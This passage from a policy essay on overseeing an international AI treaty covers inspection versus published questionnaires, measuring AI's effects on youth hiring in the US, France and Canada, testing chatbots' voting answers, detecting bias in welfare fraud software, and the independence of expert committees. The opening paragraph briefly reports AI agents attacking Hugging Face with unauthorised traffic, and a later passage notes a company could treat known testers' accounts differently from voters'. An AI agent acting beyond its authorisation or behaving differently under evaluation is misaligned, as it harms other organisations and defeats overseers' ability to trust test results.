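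The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a further argument for this side. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A body that read the company's answers in June could not have learned from them what the company had missed. Outside inspectors could have looked for themselves, though they might have missed it too.

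The case for publicity rests on how little governments will accept. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The United States voted against appointing the members of a UN panel that has no inspection powers, and the Council of Europe's convention, which provides for no international inspections, has one ratification. An AI company could publish its answers without waiting for a treaty, and hospitals and pension funds in any country could refuse to deal with companies that did not publish theirs.

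Supporters of inspection reasonably reply that political will depends on fear and can change quickly. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. States later accepted IAEA inspections, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. AI may one day frighten governments similarly, and they will then need a draft treaty ready to negotiate. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency measures and add stronger controls in stages.

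But waiting has a drawback, which they acknowledge. Their draft assumes that existing AI systems cannot do much to develop superintelligence themselves, so inspectors can concentrate on the training of new ones. That was reasonable in August 2025. By late 2026, companies were increasingly using AI to build AI, so inspectors might also have to monitor what finished models do, which is much harder. Existing inspectorates also have limits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes nuclear and chemical weapons inspections as indispensable, but points out that enforcement is difficult when the major powers are in conflict.

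The best argument for a body that can only publish its findings is that stronger institutions began this way. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined members when rumours spread, published what it found and expelled those that failed. Legislation came later. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point to Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over the bank and had expressed concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power.

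The proposed body would lack the clearing house's power to expel a bank or any other member, which makes the clearing house a weaker precedent than it appears. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that voluntary arrangements will not restrain those unwilling to comply, and that durable oversight will need a law. They also expect investors to treat the published answers as a sign that the problem is under control, which could make such a law less likely.

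Public disclosure is therefore useful now, but it cannot replace inspection for the dangers that Scher and colleagues have in mind, since no questionnaire would reveal an undeclared data centre. It could make later inspections easier by giving inspectors specific claims to check, such as who at a company can stop a training run and when that person last did so.

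## How a committee could track the effects of AI on society

Even when it is clear who can stop an AI system, researchers still have to measure its effects on people. The UN's scientific panel found large gaps in this research. A treaty committee could help fill them because it can ask every Party the same questions and repeat them a few years later.

### From a question to a finding

The committee would have to begin by narrowing its question, because nobody could check an answer to "How is AI affecting work?" A better question is whether people under 30 have found fewer permanent jobs since 2022 in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Two researchers who studied this separately should get similar figures.

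The committee then needs an indicator, which is a figure it can follow over time, and a baseline, which is the value of that figure before the AI system came into use. The welfare office now wrongly suspends benefits for 9,000 households a year. If it wrongly suspended them for 8,000 a year before it bought its software, the software may have added only about 1,000.

The committee also needs a comparison, such as similar towns that have not yet installed the software. It should announce the comparison before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick whichever one produces the most striking figure. After testing other explanations, it can send the government a draft to correct, as GREVIO does, and then publish the finding with its level of confidence.

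The committee would need to word its findings carefully. "Hiring of young translators fell" only describes a change, and one table of statistics can support it. "Hiring fell more in jobs that AI can do" describes an association. "AI reduced hiring" is a causal claim, so the committee would need evidence of what would have happened without AI.

### Structural, process and outcome indicators

The UN human rights office sorts indicators into three types, which would suit an AI treaty well. A structural indicator records whether a law or institution exists, such as a legal right for benefit claimants to have a person review an automated decision. A process indicator measures what officials do to put the law into practice, such as the share of appeals they decide within 60 days. An outcome indicator measures what happens to people. At the welfare office, it could be the number of households that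 wrongly lose their payments each year, which is 1,800 per 100,000 claimants.

A committee learns most by reading the three together. For example, the country might pass a law on human review in 2027, and by 2029 the office might decide 90 per cent of appeals on time, up from 40 per cent. If it still wrongly suspends 9,000 households, the appeals process has improved but the original decisions have not. The committee should then look at the software and at the caseworkers who approve its flags.

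Governments tend to prefer structural indicators because they can improve them by passing a law. Process indicators are easier to misread. A fall in appeals might mean that the office is making fewer mistakes, or that claimants have given up. Outcome indicators come closest to measuring what the public cares about, but they are also affected by rents, recessions and many other things besides AI.

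### Where the data could come from

**Official statistics** cover the whole population and usually come with a published method, but they are often too slow or too coarse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) studied how young Americans were faring in jobs exposed to AI. The monthly US household survey included so few people of each age in each occupation that its results were very noisy, and a larger annual survey was available only up to 2024.

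**Incident reports** can alert a committee to a harm that nobody was measuring. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to file them, and several databases collect cases from the news. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how often harm occurs. If one country reports 200 incidents and its neighbour reports five, the neighbour may not be looking for them. Gradual harms, such as a recruitment system rejecting too many women, also tend to go unreported because there is no single event to prompt a report.

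**Public registers**, such as the one in the Netherlands, list the AI systems that government bodies use. The committee could draw a random sample from a register, which is much better than studying only the offices that have already caused a scandal. Officials have to fill in the register and may leave systems out, so the committee could check it against purchasing records. If 60 welfare offices had bought fraud-detection software and only 40 appeared in the register, a third would be missing. Even a complete entry usually describes what a system is for but not how often it is wrong.

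**Impact assessments** are forecasts of the harm an AI system could cause. In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's voluntary method, assessors first study the system and its setting to decide how closely they need to examine it. They consult the people it could affect, then rate each possible harm by how likely, serious, widespread and reversible it is, and plan how to reduce the risks. The organisation that wants to use the system will often do the assessment, so it has a reason to be optimistic. A committee could still compare the forecast with what happened later. If the welfare office had predicted 500 wrongful suspensions a year and there were 9,000, it would have to explain the difference.

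**Company usage data** can show what people do with AI. Anthropic publishes an index that estimates how many of the requests to its model Claude relate to the tasks of each occupation. It also separates requests that hand a task over to the model from those where the model helps a person do it. No labour ministry has comparable information. But the index covers only Anthropic's customers, so it misses a translator who uses a rival product. Claude sorts the requests, and Anthropic decides what to release.

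**Surveys** are quick and can cover things that no administrative record contains. Genre and Parpais (2026) found in a survey that 67 per cent of French firms with 20 or more employees, excluding shops and wholesalers, were using generative AI in spring 2026. Of the firms using it, 31 per cent said that it had already made them more productive. However, some of the firms counted as users were only experimenting, and few managers can measure productivity precisely.

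Surveys of firms' plans need even more caution. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, surveyed about 5,300 firms and found that those planning to invest in AI also planned to hire more people than those that were not. But a growing firm can afford both software and staff, so this finding does not show that AI creates jobs. A committee also cannot rely on firms' own explanations for job cuts, since critics have accused companies of using AI as a scapegoat for layoffs, according to Gizmodo. Surveys of the public measure opinion. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), from the French Treasury, reports that 62 per cent of French people think AI puts jobs at risk. This is good evidence that people are worried, but it does not show whether jobs have been lost.

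**Independent tests**, such as sending a recruitment website pairs of invented CVs, show how a system behaves under test conditions, but not how many people use it or what they do with its answers.

These sources have different weaknesses, so a committee should try to use at least two that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. If payroll records and a household survey both show that hiring fell, the committee can be fairly confident that it did. Two surveys of the same managers would be much weaker evidence, because the managers could make the same mistake in both.

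### When does a difference count as AI's effect?

In a hypothetical country, employers hire 100,000 people a year into jobs that AI could do and 100,000 into other jobs. After a new generation of chatbots appears, hiring falls by 10 per cent in the jobs that AI could do and by 7 per cent in the others. The difference is 3 percentage points, or 3,000 hires.

It would be wrong to attribute the whole drop of 10,000 hires in the exposed jobs to AI, because hiring also fell by 7 per cent in jobs where AI could do little. Allowing for a fall of that size leaves 3,000, but even this may overstate or understate AI's effect. The figure is accurate only if hiring in both groups would have fallen by 7 per cent without AI, which nobody can observe.

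A 10 per cent fall in hiring in jobs exposed to AI is compatible with different estimates of AI's effect. If higher interest rates hurt banks and software firms more than hospitals, hiring in the exposed jobs might have fallen by 9 per cent without AI, and the effect would be 1 percentage point. If the exposed jobs had been growing unusually fast, hiring might have fallen by only 5 per cent without AI, and the effect would be 5 points.

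The committee can test the assumption by looking at earlier years. If hiring in the two groups moved in step from 2015 to 2022, a gap that opened in 2023 would be stronger evidence of an effect from AI. If the exposed jobs were already losing 2 points a year relative to the others, only 1 of the 3 points would be new. The committee can also look at people whom AI should affect less. A general decline in office work should hurt 45-year-old accountants as well as 23-year-old ones.

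AI may also change hiring in the comparison group, and data from earlier years cannot show whether it has. Young people who fail to find office work may apply to restaurants, and restaurants may hire more staff because applicants are plentiful. Hiring in "other jobs" would then be higher than without AI, and the 3-point gap would exaggerate the damage.

### Young workers in the United States, France and Canada

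In 2026, researchers in three countries examined whether AI was making it harder for young people to find work, and reached different answers.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, the American team, used records from the payroll company ADP. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, then compared the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

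After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment in the more exposed occupations is now 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier, this gap was 15 per cent.

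They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Employment across all ages grew by about 6 per cent in the sample, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The declines among young people occurred mainly because firms hired fewer of them. These declines were concentrated in occupations where Claude's users tend to hand tasks over to it, as one would expect if AI were replacing junior staff.

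The team nevertheless calls these results descriptive and, with good reason, does not claim that AI caused them. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, so part of their later decline only undid that boom. But they had returned to roughly their earlier position by November 2022 and kept falling, so the boom cannot explain all of the decline. Education matters more, because the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from about 18 points to 9 once the researchers allow for how many graduates each occupation employs. The lower figure may be fairer if graduates were struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling. It may also understate AI's effect, since AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

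The Banque de France published the French study, *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in October. The study examined hires and departures under permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. A language model rated how well AI could do each occupation's tasks, taking account of the expertise, physical presence and human contact they require.

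Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, a gap that narrows with age. But Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

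Statistics Canada reached a more reassuring conclusion in November, finding little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

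### Why the three answers differ

The American figure measures how many young people have jobs, while the French one measures how many were hired in a given period. Young people in France are also leaving exposed jobs less often, with departures down 23 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the least exposed jobs.

If a group of exposed occupations used to hire 100 young people a month and lose 100, then with the French percentages it would now hire 72 and lose 77, shrinking by five a month. A group of the least exposed occupations with the same starting numbers would hire 92.5 and lose 94, shrinking by 1.5. The hiring gap of almost 21 points becomes a difference of only 3.5 workers a month, which would be easy to miss in a firm's total headcount.

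For the same reason, the 75,000 fewer hires a year in Le Monde Informatique's headline do not mean that AI eliminated 75,000 jobs. Many of those hires did not happen because the previous employee stayed. If 75,000 is the whole decline in hiring in exposed occupations, about 20,000 of it matches the decline in the least exposed ones.

A committee's findings would also depend on which data it used. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. For young workers, it shows the most exposed fifth of occupations falling 13 points behind the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the annual national survey, the gap is 2 points, which is small enough to be chance. A committee that quoted only the ADP figure would probably exaggerate the national change.

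Canada's economy also had other problems. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) reports that the weakness in the country's youth labour market is concentrated among teenagers, more than a fifth of whom were unemployed by mid-2026. Few teenagers work as translators or financial analysts. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), could not determine whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or the trade dispute with the United States. A modest effect of AI is hard to detect when hiring is falling almost everywhere.

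There are hints in Canada that AI may be reducing hiring in some occupations. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more difficulty getting work in occupations highly exposed to AI, although workers in those occupations are no more likely than others to lose or leave a job. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites Statistics Canada figures in which almost 90 per cent of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment, but hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding had dropped sharply.

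### What a careful committee could state

With this evidence, a committee could say with high confidence that young people in the United States and France have fared worse in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs since late 2022. It could add that the change has come mainly through hiring. An Irish government report and the Bank of Canada found the same pattern, and SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, points to similar results for Britain.

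The committee could call AI a plausible cause of part of the gap, with moderate confidence, because the gap has kept widening, is largest among the young, and in the United States is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks. But it should not put a number on AI's share. It should also report evidence against this view. The OECD (2026) notes that the job market for young people began to worsen before chatbots existed, and that young people are usually among the first to suffer when hiring slows.

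None of the three studies found that AI has caused mass unemployment, so the committee could not say that it has. It also could not assure governments that AI has had no effect, because the studies could have missed a small one.

The committee could then ask the Parties for the missing data. Every government could supply figures on hires and departures by age and occupation, counted in the same way, and add a question about AI to an existing survey of employers. Researchers could then compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. This comparison would not conclusively show whether AI changed hiring, because firms that adopt early differ from the rest and may cut hiring in anticipation. Still, comparable figures from three countries would be far more informative than figures each country counted differently.

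### Chatbots' answers about voting

Elections raise a different difficulty, which is getting access to the product voters use. Suppose a month before an election, a charity asks seven chatbots practical questions about voting, such as how to register and when the polls close, and finds that 14 per cent of the answers are wrong or outdated.

That average could hide large differences between chatbots. If every chatbot gets the same number of questions, and three of them give bad answers 33, 25 and 10 per cent of the time, the other four must average 7.5 per cent. A voter's risk of bad information would then depend heavily on which chatbot she used.

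The company with the worst result might object that the charity tested its developer interface, where some safeguards are inactive. Software firms use this interface to build a model into their own products, while ordinary voters use the website or the app. The charity might answer that a smaller test of the website gave similar results.

The objection is fair in principle. A company may add an election notice or a link to official information to its website but not to its developer interface, so test results from one don't necessarily apply to the other. The charity's reply would weaken the objection considerably, but readers would need separate results for each interface to judge the dispute properly.

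Testers often have reason to choose the developer interface, because it lets them send thousands of questions automatically, which companies' terms for their consumer products often forbid. Outsiders may therefore have to choose between a small test of the consumer product and a large test that the company can dismiss as unrealistic. The company could also treat a known tester's account more carefully than a voter's.

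A treaty committee could remove much of this uncertainty by agreeing on terms of access beforehand. Parties could require large providers to allow automated tests of their consumer products through accounts that look like those of ordinary users. The testers would record the date, product version, settings and full answer, and would let the company check how the answers were graded before publication. They would keep the questions secret until publication so that nobody could correct those particular answers in advance.

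The committee would also need to ask each chatbot enough questions. If a chatbot gets 28 of 200 answers wrong, its measured error rate is 14 per cent, but the true rate could reasonably be between 9 and 19 per cent. A fall to 10 per cent the following month might be due to chance.

Even a perfect test of a chatbot's answers would not measure their effect on an election. If a million people asked a chatbot how to vote and 14 per cent got wrong or outdated information, 140,000 people would be misinformed, but some would check the answer elsewhere and some of the errors would be harmless. To estimate how many people failed to vote as a result, researchers would have to survey voters and find out how often people make mistakes when they rely on a search engine or a neighbour's advice. The committee could reasonably ask the companies to correct their answers without waiting for that research,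 because giving a wrong polling date has no benefit to weigh against the harm.

### Discrimination that an average hides

The employment studies already show that an average can hide losses in a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so their losses barely affect the total. The effects may also differ by sex. Of the roughly 4.5 million French employees most exposed to generative AI, nearly 63 per cent are women, compared with 49.5 per cent of all employees, according to *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026). AI may help a secretary as easily as replace her, so exposure does not prove harm, but the imbalance is a good reason to publish hiring figures for women and men separately.

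The welfare office's software flags 2 per cent of all claimants, but it flags 5 per cent of immigrant households and 1.25 per cent of the others. The ministry might reply that immigrants commit more fraud, so a committee would need to check how often the flags are right for each group.

Suppose investigators confirm fraud in 300 of the 5,000 immigrant households flagged and in 700 of the 5,000 other households flagged. A flag would then be right 6 per cent of the time for immigrants and 14 per cent of the time for everyone else. This suggests that the software flags immigrants on weaker grounds, and makes the ministry's defence look much less plausible. The difference is not conclusive, because one group may contain more blatant cases, which would raise its average. To check for this, the committee could examine borderline flags in both groups. Better still, the office could investigate 2,000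 claimants chosen at random, since it currently learns about fraud only in cases the software flags.

If the office does not record who is an immigrant, the national statistics office could sometimes match the list of flagged households with its population register and return only the totals. The committee would get its two percentages without the caseworkers learning anything new about any family.

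In September 2026 the Council of Europe published a step-by-step guide by Louise Hooper, Ylja Remmits and Ioanna Papageorgiou for national equality bodies investigating discrimination by AI systems (announced in *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?*, Council of Europe, 2026). It helps investigators identify which systems played a part in a decision, gather the necessary information, assess it legally and technically, and find a remedy. Equality bodies from Belgium, Finland and Portugal worked with the project's experts for two years. If a treaty committee asked every Party's equality body to use the same method, it could compare their findings, which is rarely possible when each country investigates in its own way.

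### Is this a legal committee's job?

Governments could object that none of them agreed to have a committee track AI's effects on society. A state that ratifies a treaty accepts review of its duties under that treaty, and the AI convention creates no duty to keep young people in work. The committee's members would mostly be lawyers, who might handle economic evidence badly. If the committee published a doubtful claim about unemployment, every ministry it criticised would have an excuse to ignore its findings on discrimination. The ILO's experts faced decades of opposition for interpreting a labour treaty, even though that was much closer to their task than labour economics would be to an AI committee's.

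In May 2021 the Council of Europe consulted more than 200 participants on a possible AI treaty. According to Hoxtell, they broadly supported a binding text but disagreed about how strong its monitoring should be.

The objection has some force for employment but very little for discrimination. A committee cannot decide whether software treats immigrants equally without comparing how often it flags them and other people, so the statistics are part of the legal judgment. The convention also requires Parties to protect democratic processes and to monitor AI's adverse impacts on human rights and democracy. A committee could therefore ask what a government knows about chatbots that give voters the wrong polling date.

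Waiting for certainty also has drawbacks, as the UN panel warned. One reason, according to Hoxtell, is that delay lets a technology become entrenched and so harder to regulate. A committee that looked only at proven breaches would usually respond after the technology had become entrenched.

The committee should keep the two kinds of work separate. Where the treaty imposes a duty, the committee would hire or borrow statisticians, measure the effect and say whether the state has complied. On jobs, wages and similar matters, it would collect comparable figures from the Parties, publish them without judging the Parties, and leave the interpretation to economists and to an assessment panel such as the UN's. The Conference of the Parties could write this division into the committee's mandate. A government could still dispute what the hiring figures mean, but it could not complain that the committee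 had held it responsible for unemployment.

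## Powers, independence and results compared

Once a committee has measured a harm, it has to publish the figure, and somebody has to act on it. Existing bodies differ widely in both respects. The UN human rights committees are the largest group. Each monitors one treaty by reading governments' reports, questioning their delegations and publishing its conclusions. Most can also examine complaints from individuals.

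| Body | Who appoints members | Officials and company staff | Term | Who pays | What it can demand | Does it publish? | Who acts on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI convention's Conference of the Parties | Each Party sends representatives | Officials sit as delegates | None fixed | Council of Europe; outside Parties contribute | A report within two years, then periodically | No duty to | The Conference, by recommendation |
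| GREVIO | Committee of the Parties | Must be independent; treaty does not name officials | 4 years, renewable once | Council of Europe | Answers to a questionnaire; urgent reports | Yes | Committee of the Parties |
| CPT | Committee of Ministers | Must be independent; treaty does not name officials | 4 years, renewable twice | Council of Europe, plus some extra funds from states | Entry to places of detention, files, private interviews | If the government agrees, or by public statement | The government |
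| ILO experts | Governing Body | Serve in a personal capacity | 3 years, up to 15 in total | ILO | Reports on ratified conventions | Yes | Governments, unions and employers in the standards committee |
| UN human rights committees | Mostly the Parties | No general ban on officials; guidelines discourage ties to the executive | 4 years, usually renewable | UN | Periodic reports; inquiries under some treaties | Yes | The government; the committee follows up |
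| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Excludes AI providers' staff | 2 years, no limit on renewals | Commission, for work it requests | Company documents, through the Commission | Opinions and recommendations, without trade secrets | AI Office and Commission |
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly | Excludes UN staff; admits company staff | 3 years | Three governments and a private fund | Nothing | Yes | Nobody has to |
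| Ozone treaty's TEAP | Meeting of the Parties | Excludes government representatives; admits industry staff | Up to 4 years at a time | Relies largely on volunteers | Nothing | Yes | Meeting of the Parties |

### What the stronger bodies give up

None of these bodies can enter public offices at will, publish whatever it finds and also count on a political body to respond. The CPT has the best access but needs a government's consent to publish a report. GREVIO, the ILO's experts and the UN committees publish freely but rely mainly on information that others send them. The EU's panel can obtain company documents only through the Commission, which also chooses the panel's members. Governments seem willing to grant a body one strong power as long as they keep control of something else.

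An expert body needs an audience for its reports more than it needs powers of investigation. Neither TEAP nor the UN's AI panel can demand information, but only TEAP reports to governments that must reconsider their rules on a fixed timetable. An AI committee that is unlikely to get inspection powers should therefore press for a guaranteed place on the Conference's agenda, which is a much smaller concession for governments to make.

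The length of a term matters too. An ILO expert can serve for 15 years, long enough for an engineer's knowledge of AI to become badly outdated. Members of the EU's panel need the Commission's approval every two years, which gives them a reason to please it. A single term of five or six years would avoid both problems. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights serve one nine-year term and cannot be re-elected.

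### Independence from governments

The chairs of the UN committees endorsed the United Nations' *Guidelines on the independence and impartiality of members* (2012) at a meeting in Addis Ababa in June 2012. These "Addis Ababa guidelines" require members to be independent and to appear so to "a reasonable observer". Members may not take instructions from anyone, and nobody can remove them during their term unless the treaty allows it.

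Members must also stay out of any review where they have a conflict of interest. They may watch the public hearing but cannot attend the private meetings where their colleagues draft the conclusions. A member with two nationalities must stay out of the reviews of both countries.

Some committees go further. Members of the Committee on the Rights of the Child do not speak in the public review of a country in conflict with their own, according to the United Nations' *Mapping the practices of treaty bodies* (2020). The Committee against Torture also considers where a member lives.

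Under the guidelines, ties to the executive branch compromise a member's independence. But the guidelines cannot change who is eligible under the treaties, and governments have often elected their own officials. The United Nations' *Background information on enhancing and strengthening the expertise and independence* (2012), a paper for the Addis Ababa meeting, counted 31 diplomats and government officials on the committees (18.1 per cent of members) and 49 academics (28.7 per cent).

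Keeping an official out of her own country's review does not remove her conflict of interest. A deputy welfare minister on an AI committee might withdraw when it reviews her country, then argue during a neighbour's review the next month that sixty days is a reasonable time to decide an appeal. If her colleagues agree, they will find it hard to demand thirty days from her own ministry later.

Elections to the UN committees do little to filter out such candidates. Few countries select their nominees through an open competition, and nobody assesses the nominees' merits transparently before the vote. Governments sometimes also present a "clean slate", with exactly as many candidates as seats, which leaves voters no choice.

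The political scientist Valentina Carraro interviewed people involved in the system and found that visible differences in members' expertise and independence damage the credibility of the committees as a whole. She reports in Maastricht University's *When states elect the experts* that people regard academics as more objective than members with close ties to a government. This is evidence about reputation, and an official may judge a case as fairly as a professor, but a committee that can only persuade needs to look impartial.

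*How independent are independent human rights experts?*, from the Swiss foreign policy think tank foraus, reviews studies of UN experts and concludes that they keep at least some independence from the states that elect them, and that their judgments tend to be fairly objective and well informed. Election by governments can therefore weaken a committee's independence without necessarily removing it.

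An AI treaty could reduce this weakness by excluding serving ministers, diplomats and ministry staff from the committee. It could also copy the CPT's rule that each country proposes three candidates for its seat, and ask an outside panel to publish an opinion on them. The head of an independent data protection authority is a harder case because she knows how public offices use software and does not answer to a minister, but the committee may have to judge whether her own authority works properly. Excluding her from that review would probably be enough.

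The guidelines rely first on each member's conscience. If she does not act, the chair should remind her of the rules, and the committee can then take measures. In several committees, the other members decide without her in the room. They can exclude her from a discussion but usually cannot dismiss her. This protects good members from angry governments, but it also keeps bad appointees in place until the next election.

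### Independence from companies

The guidelines, written by the chairs, focus mainly on influence from governments. They mention private corporations once, alongside charities and universities, in a list of organisations where a decision-making post might create a conflict of interest. Elsewhere they treat a member's current or past employment as a possible source of bias. An AI committee would need fuller rules on ties to companies, because a large share of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the firms that sell them.

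Withdrawing from individual reviews also works badly for company staff. If a committee monitors 40 countries, a member who withdraws only from the review of her own country misses one review. An employee of a software company that sells to 30 of those governments would have to miss 30, or three-quarters of the work.

The EU's approach, which excludes anyone employed by an AI provider, is therefore better for a compliance committee than the disclosure rules of TEAP or the UN's AI panel. The committee would lose some practical knowledge, but it could recover much of it by questioning company engineers as witnesses, without giving them a vote on the conclusions.

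Two gaps would remain. People move between companies and public bodies, so a waiting period of a year or two before and after a term would be sensible. Academics can also depend on companies, which may pay for their research or give them free computing power. An AI committee should require members to declare both kinds of support and should publish the declarations, as critics have asked the UN's AI panel to do.

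### The Council of Europe's agreement with Microsoft

The Council of Europe and Microsoft signed a cooperation agreement on AI and responsible technological development in Strasbourg in early October 2026, according to *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement* (Daws, 2026). The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as a framework for cooperation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Such frameworks usually leave the details to later projects, so the agreement's effect on independence will depend largely on what those projects are and who pays for them.

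Microsoft has been a partner in the Council of Europe's work on cybercrime since 2006. The Council of Europe (2013) announced that the company would contribute to a new project helping countries to apply the cybercrime convention. A company has therefore already supported work to apply a Council of Europe treaty, though this is different from judging whether governments have applied it.

In 2017 Microsoft also joined a wider partnership with technology firms, which by June 2022 had 25 members, 13 of them American, including Apple, Google and Facebook. Under the standard terms published by the Council of Europe (2022), the partners share information and exchange views, but neither side has to support anything the other does. The Committee of Ministers decides case by case which companies may take part in which of the organisation's bodies. A company's membership can also end quickly. The Secretary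 General expelled Sberbank, a Russian bank, on 4 March 2022, eight days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began.

The terms also allow a company to use the Council of Europe's logo to publicise the partnership, within the organisation's design rules. The privilege is small, but an official choosing software for a welfare office might mistake the logo for an endorsement.

The organisation has a reasonable case for cooperating with technology businesses. Hanne Juncher, one of its directors, called them "systemic players" in a speech, *AI and Human Rights* (2025). They build and run the systems that governments want to regulate, and officials who never speak to them will write poor rules. Their role is also a reason to keep some distance, since Microsoft sells AI products to public authorities whose use of AI the convention covers.

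No expert committee exists under the AI convention, so the agreement does not compromise one now, but it could matter if one is created. The committee's staff would probably belong to the Council of Europe, and some of them might also run projects with Microsoft. An employee who drafts questions about a Microsoft system should not also be asking the company to support a conference. The Council of Europe could prevent this by keeping company money out of the committee's budget, giving the committee separate staff, and publishing the text of each agreement with any sums involved.

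### Independence from the host organisation

Few expert committees employ their own staff. The host organisation provides the people who sort the evidence, prepare the files and often write the first draft. In 2014 the UN General Assembly reminded the UN Secretariat and everyone else involved to respect the independence of committee members.

The way a host recruits experts also affects how freely they can speak. In November 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) was looking for up to 150 specialists in data protection and privacy to support its projects and intergovernmental work until May 2030. The Conference of the Parties could set up a similar pool for AI much more quickly than an elected committee. But consultants depend on the host for their next assignment, so one who embarrassed an important member state might not get another.

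An AI committee would be safer if it chose its own topics, had a say in appointing its senior staff and could publish without the host's approval. The EU's panel gives up some of this freedom but gains access to a regulator that can fine companies. A committee that reviews governments gets no comparable benefit from a close tie to its host.

### Does expert review change what governments do?

*Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), by Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons, provides the most direct evidence. It uses data on the reports that governments sent to the UN Committee against Torture to compare their participation with measures of how widespread torture was in each country. Countries that took part in the reporting process tended to have less torture afterwards.

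They also looked for signs of how this might happen, and found that civil society groups wrote shadow reports, newspapers covered the reviews, and parliaments discussed laws against torture. This makes the statistical result more believable, because a report that nobody at home noticed could hardly have changed much. But measures of how widespread torture is do not count victims, so the study is evidence that reviews reduce torture, though it cannot show how many prisoners they spare.

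Creamer and Simmons followed this with *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), which covers several treaties and describes four ways reporting can improve rights. Officials may come to accept the committee's standards, ministries may learn to do their jobs better, domestic groups may use the review to mobilise, and the committee's work may develop the law. With an AI committee, learning by ministries could matter early on, since many have never checked how often their software is wrong.

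Krommendijk's research is less encouraging. He followed UN committees' recommendations in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland, and found that they usually had little effect unless domestic groups took them up. This is compatible with Creamer and Simmons' results, but it suggests that a well-written report will achieve little by itself, even in a country with honest courts and a free press.

The best-known sceptical study is Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002). She examined 166 countries over nearly four decades, in five areas that included torture, fair trials and genocide. Countries that had ratified a treaty often did no better than similar countries that had not, and sometimes did worse. Hathaway suggested that governments get credit for good intentions when they ratify a treaty, and that weak monitoring then lets them avoid acting on those intentions.

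Her study measured the effect of ratifying a treaty, not of going through a review. Her explanation is an argument for stronger monitoring. It also fits the AI convention well, because a government can gain favourable headlines by joining and then wait years before anyone asks it a difficult question.

Critics also questioned her measurements. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks argued in 2003 that records of abuse are unreliable, partly because a government that opens its prisons to outsiders will appear to have more abuse than one that keeps them closed. They objected, too, to treating ratification as the moment a treaty starts to work, since a government may change its laws before ratifying or over many years afterwards.

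Monitors have become more thorough over the decades and count more kinds of treatment as abuse. If they recorded 100 beatings in five prisons in 1985 and 100 in 20 prisons in 2015, the total is the same, but the number per prison has fallen from 20 to five. When Christopher Fariss later adjusted for these changes in monitoring, he found that ratification is associated with better treatment.

An AI committee would face this problem as soon as a country's welfare office began counting wrongful benefit suspensions. The committee should treat the first honest figures as a baseline, not as a reason to rank that country below its neighbours.

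### Why selection makes the effect hard to measure

Governments choose whether to ratify a treaty and, in practice, whether to report on time. Those that do may already have been improving, so comparing them with other countries can overstate the effect of the review. Suppose wrongful benefit suspensions fell by 20 per cent in countries that reported and did not change elsewhere. If the reporting countries had just elected governments that wanted to fix their welfare systems and would have cut these errors by 15 per cent anyway, the review would account for only 5 percentage points of the fall.

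Selection can also make a useful committee look harmful. If the CPT returns most often to the countries it is most worried about, a researcher who simply compared visits with ill-treatment might conclude that visits make ill-treatment worse.

Statistical methods can reduce this problem by comparing countries with similar incomes, courts and histories, but they can't eliminate it because nobody can measure how sincerely a government wants to improve.

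A new AI committee could do better by reviewing Parties in random order. With 24 Parties, it might review 12 in the first two years and the other 12 in the next two, so every Party would eventually get the same review. If every Party had recorded its error rates from the beginning, comparing the two halves after the first two years would give some evidence of the review's effect.

Twenty-four countries are too few to detect a small effect, and governments still waiting for review might improve after reading the others' reviews. The committee could therefore also draw lots within countries, for example by closely examining 40 of 80 welfare offices, chosen by lot, and comparing them with the other 40 a year later.

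### What happens when the money runs short

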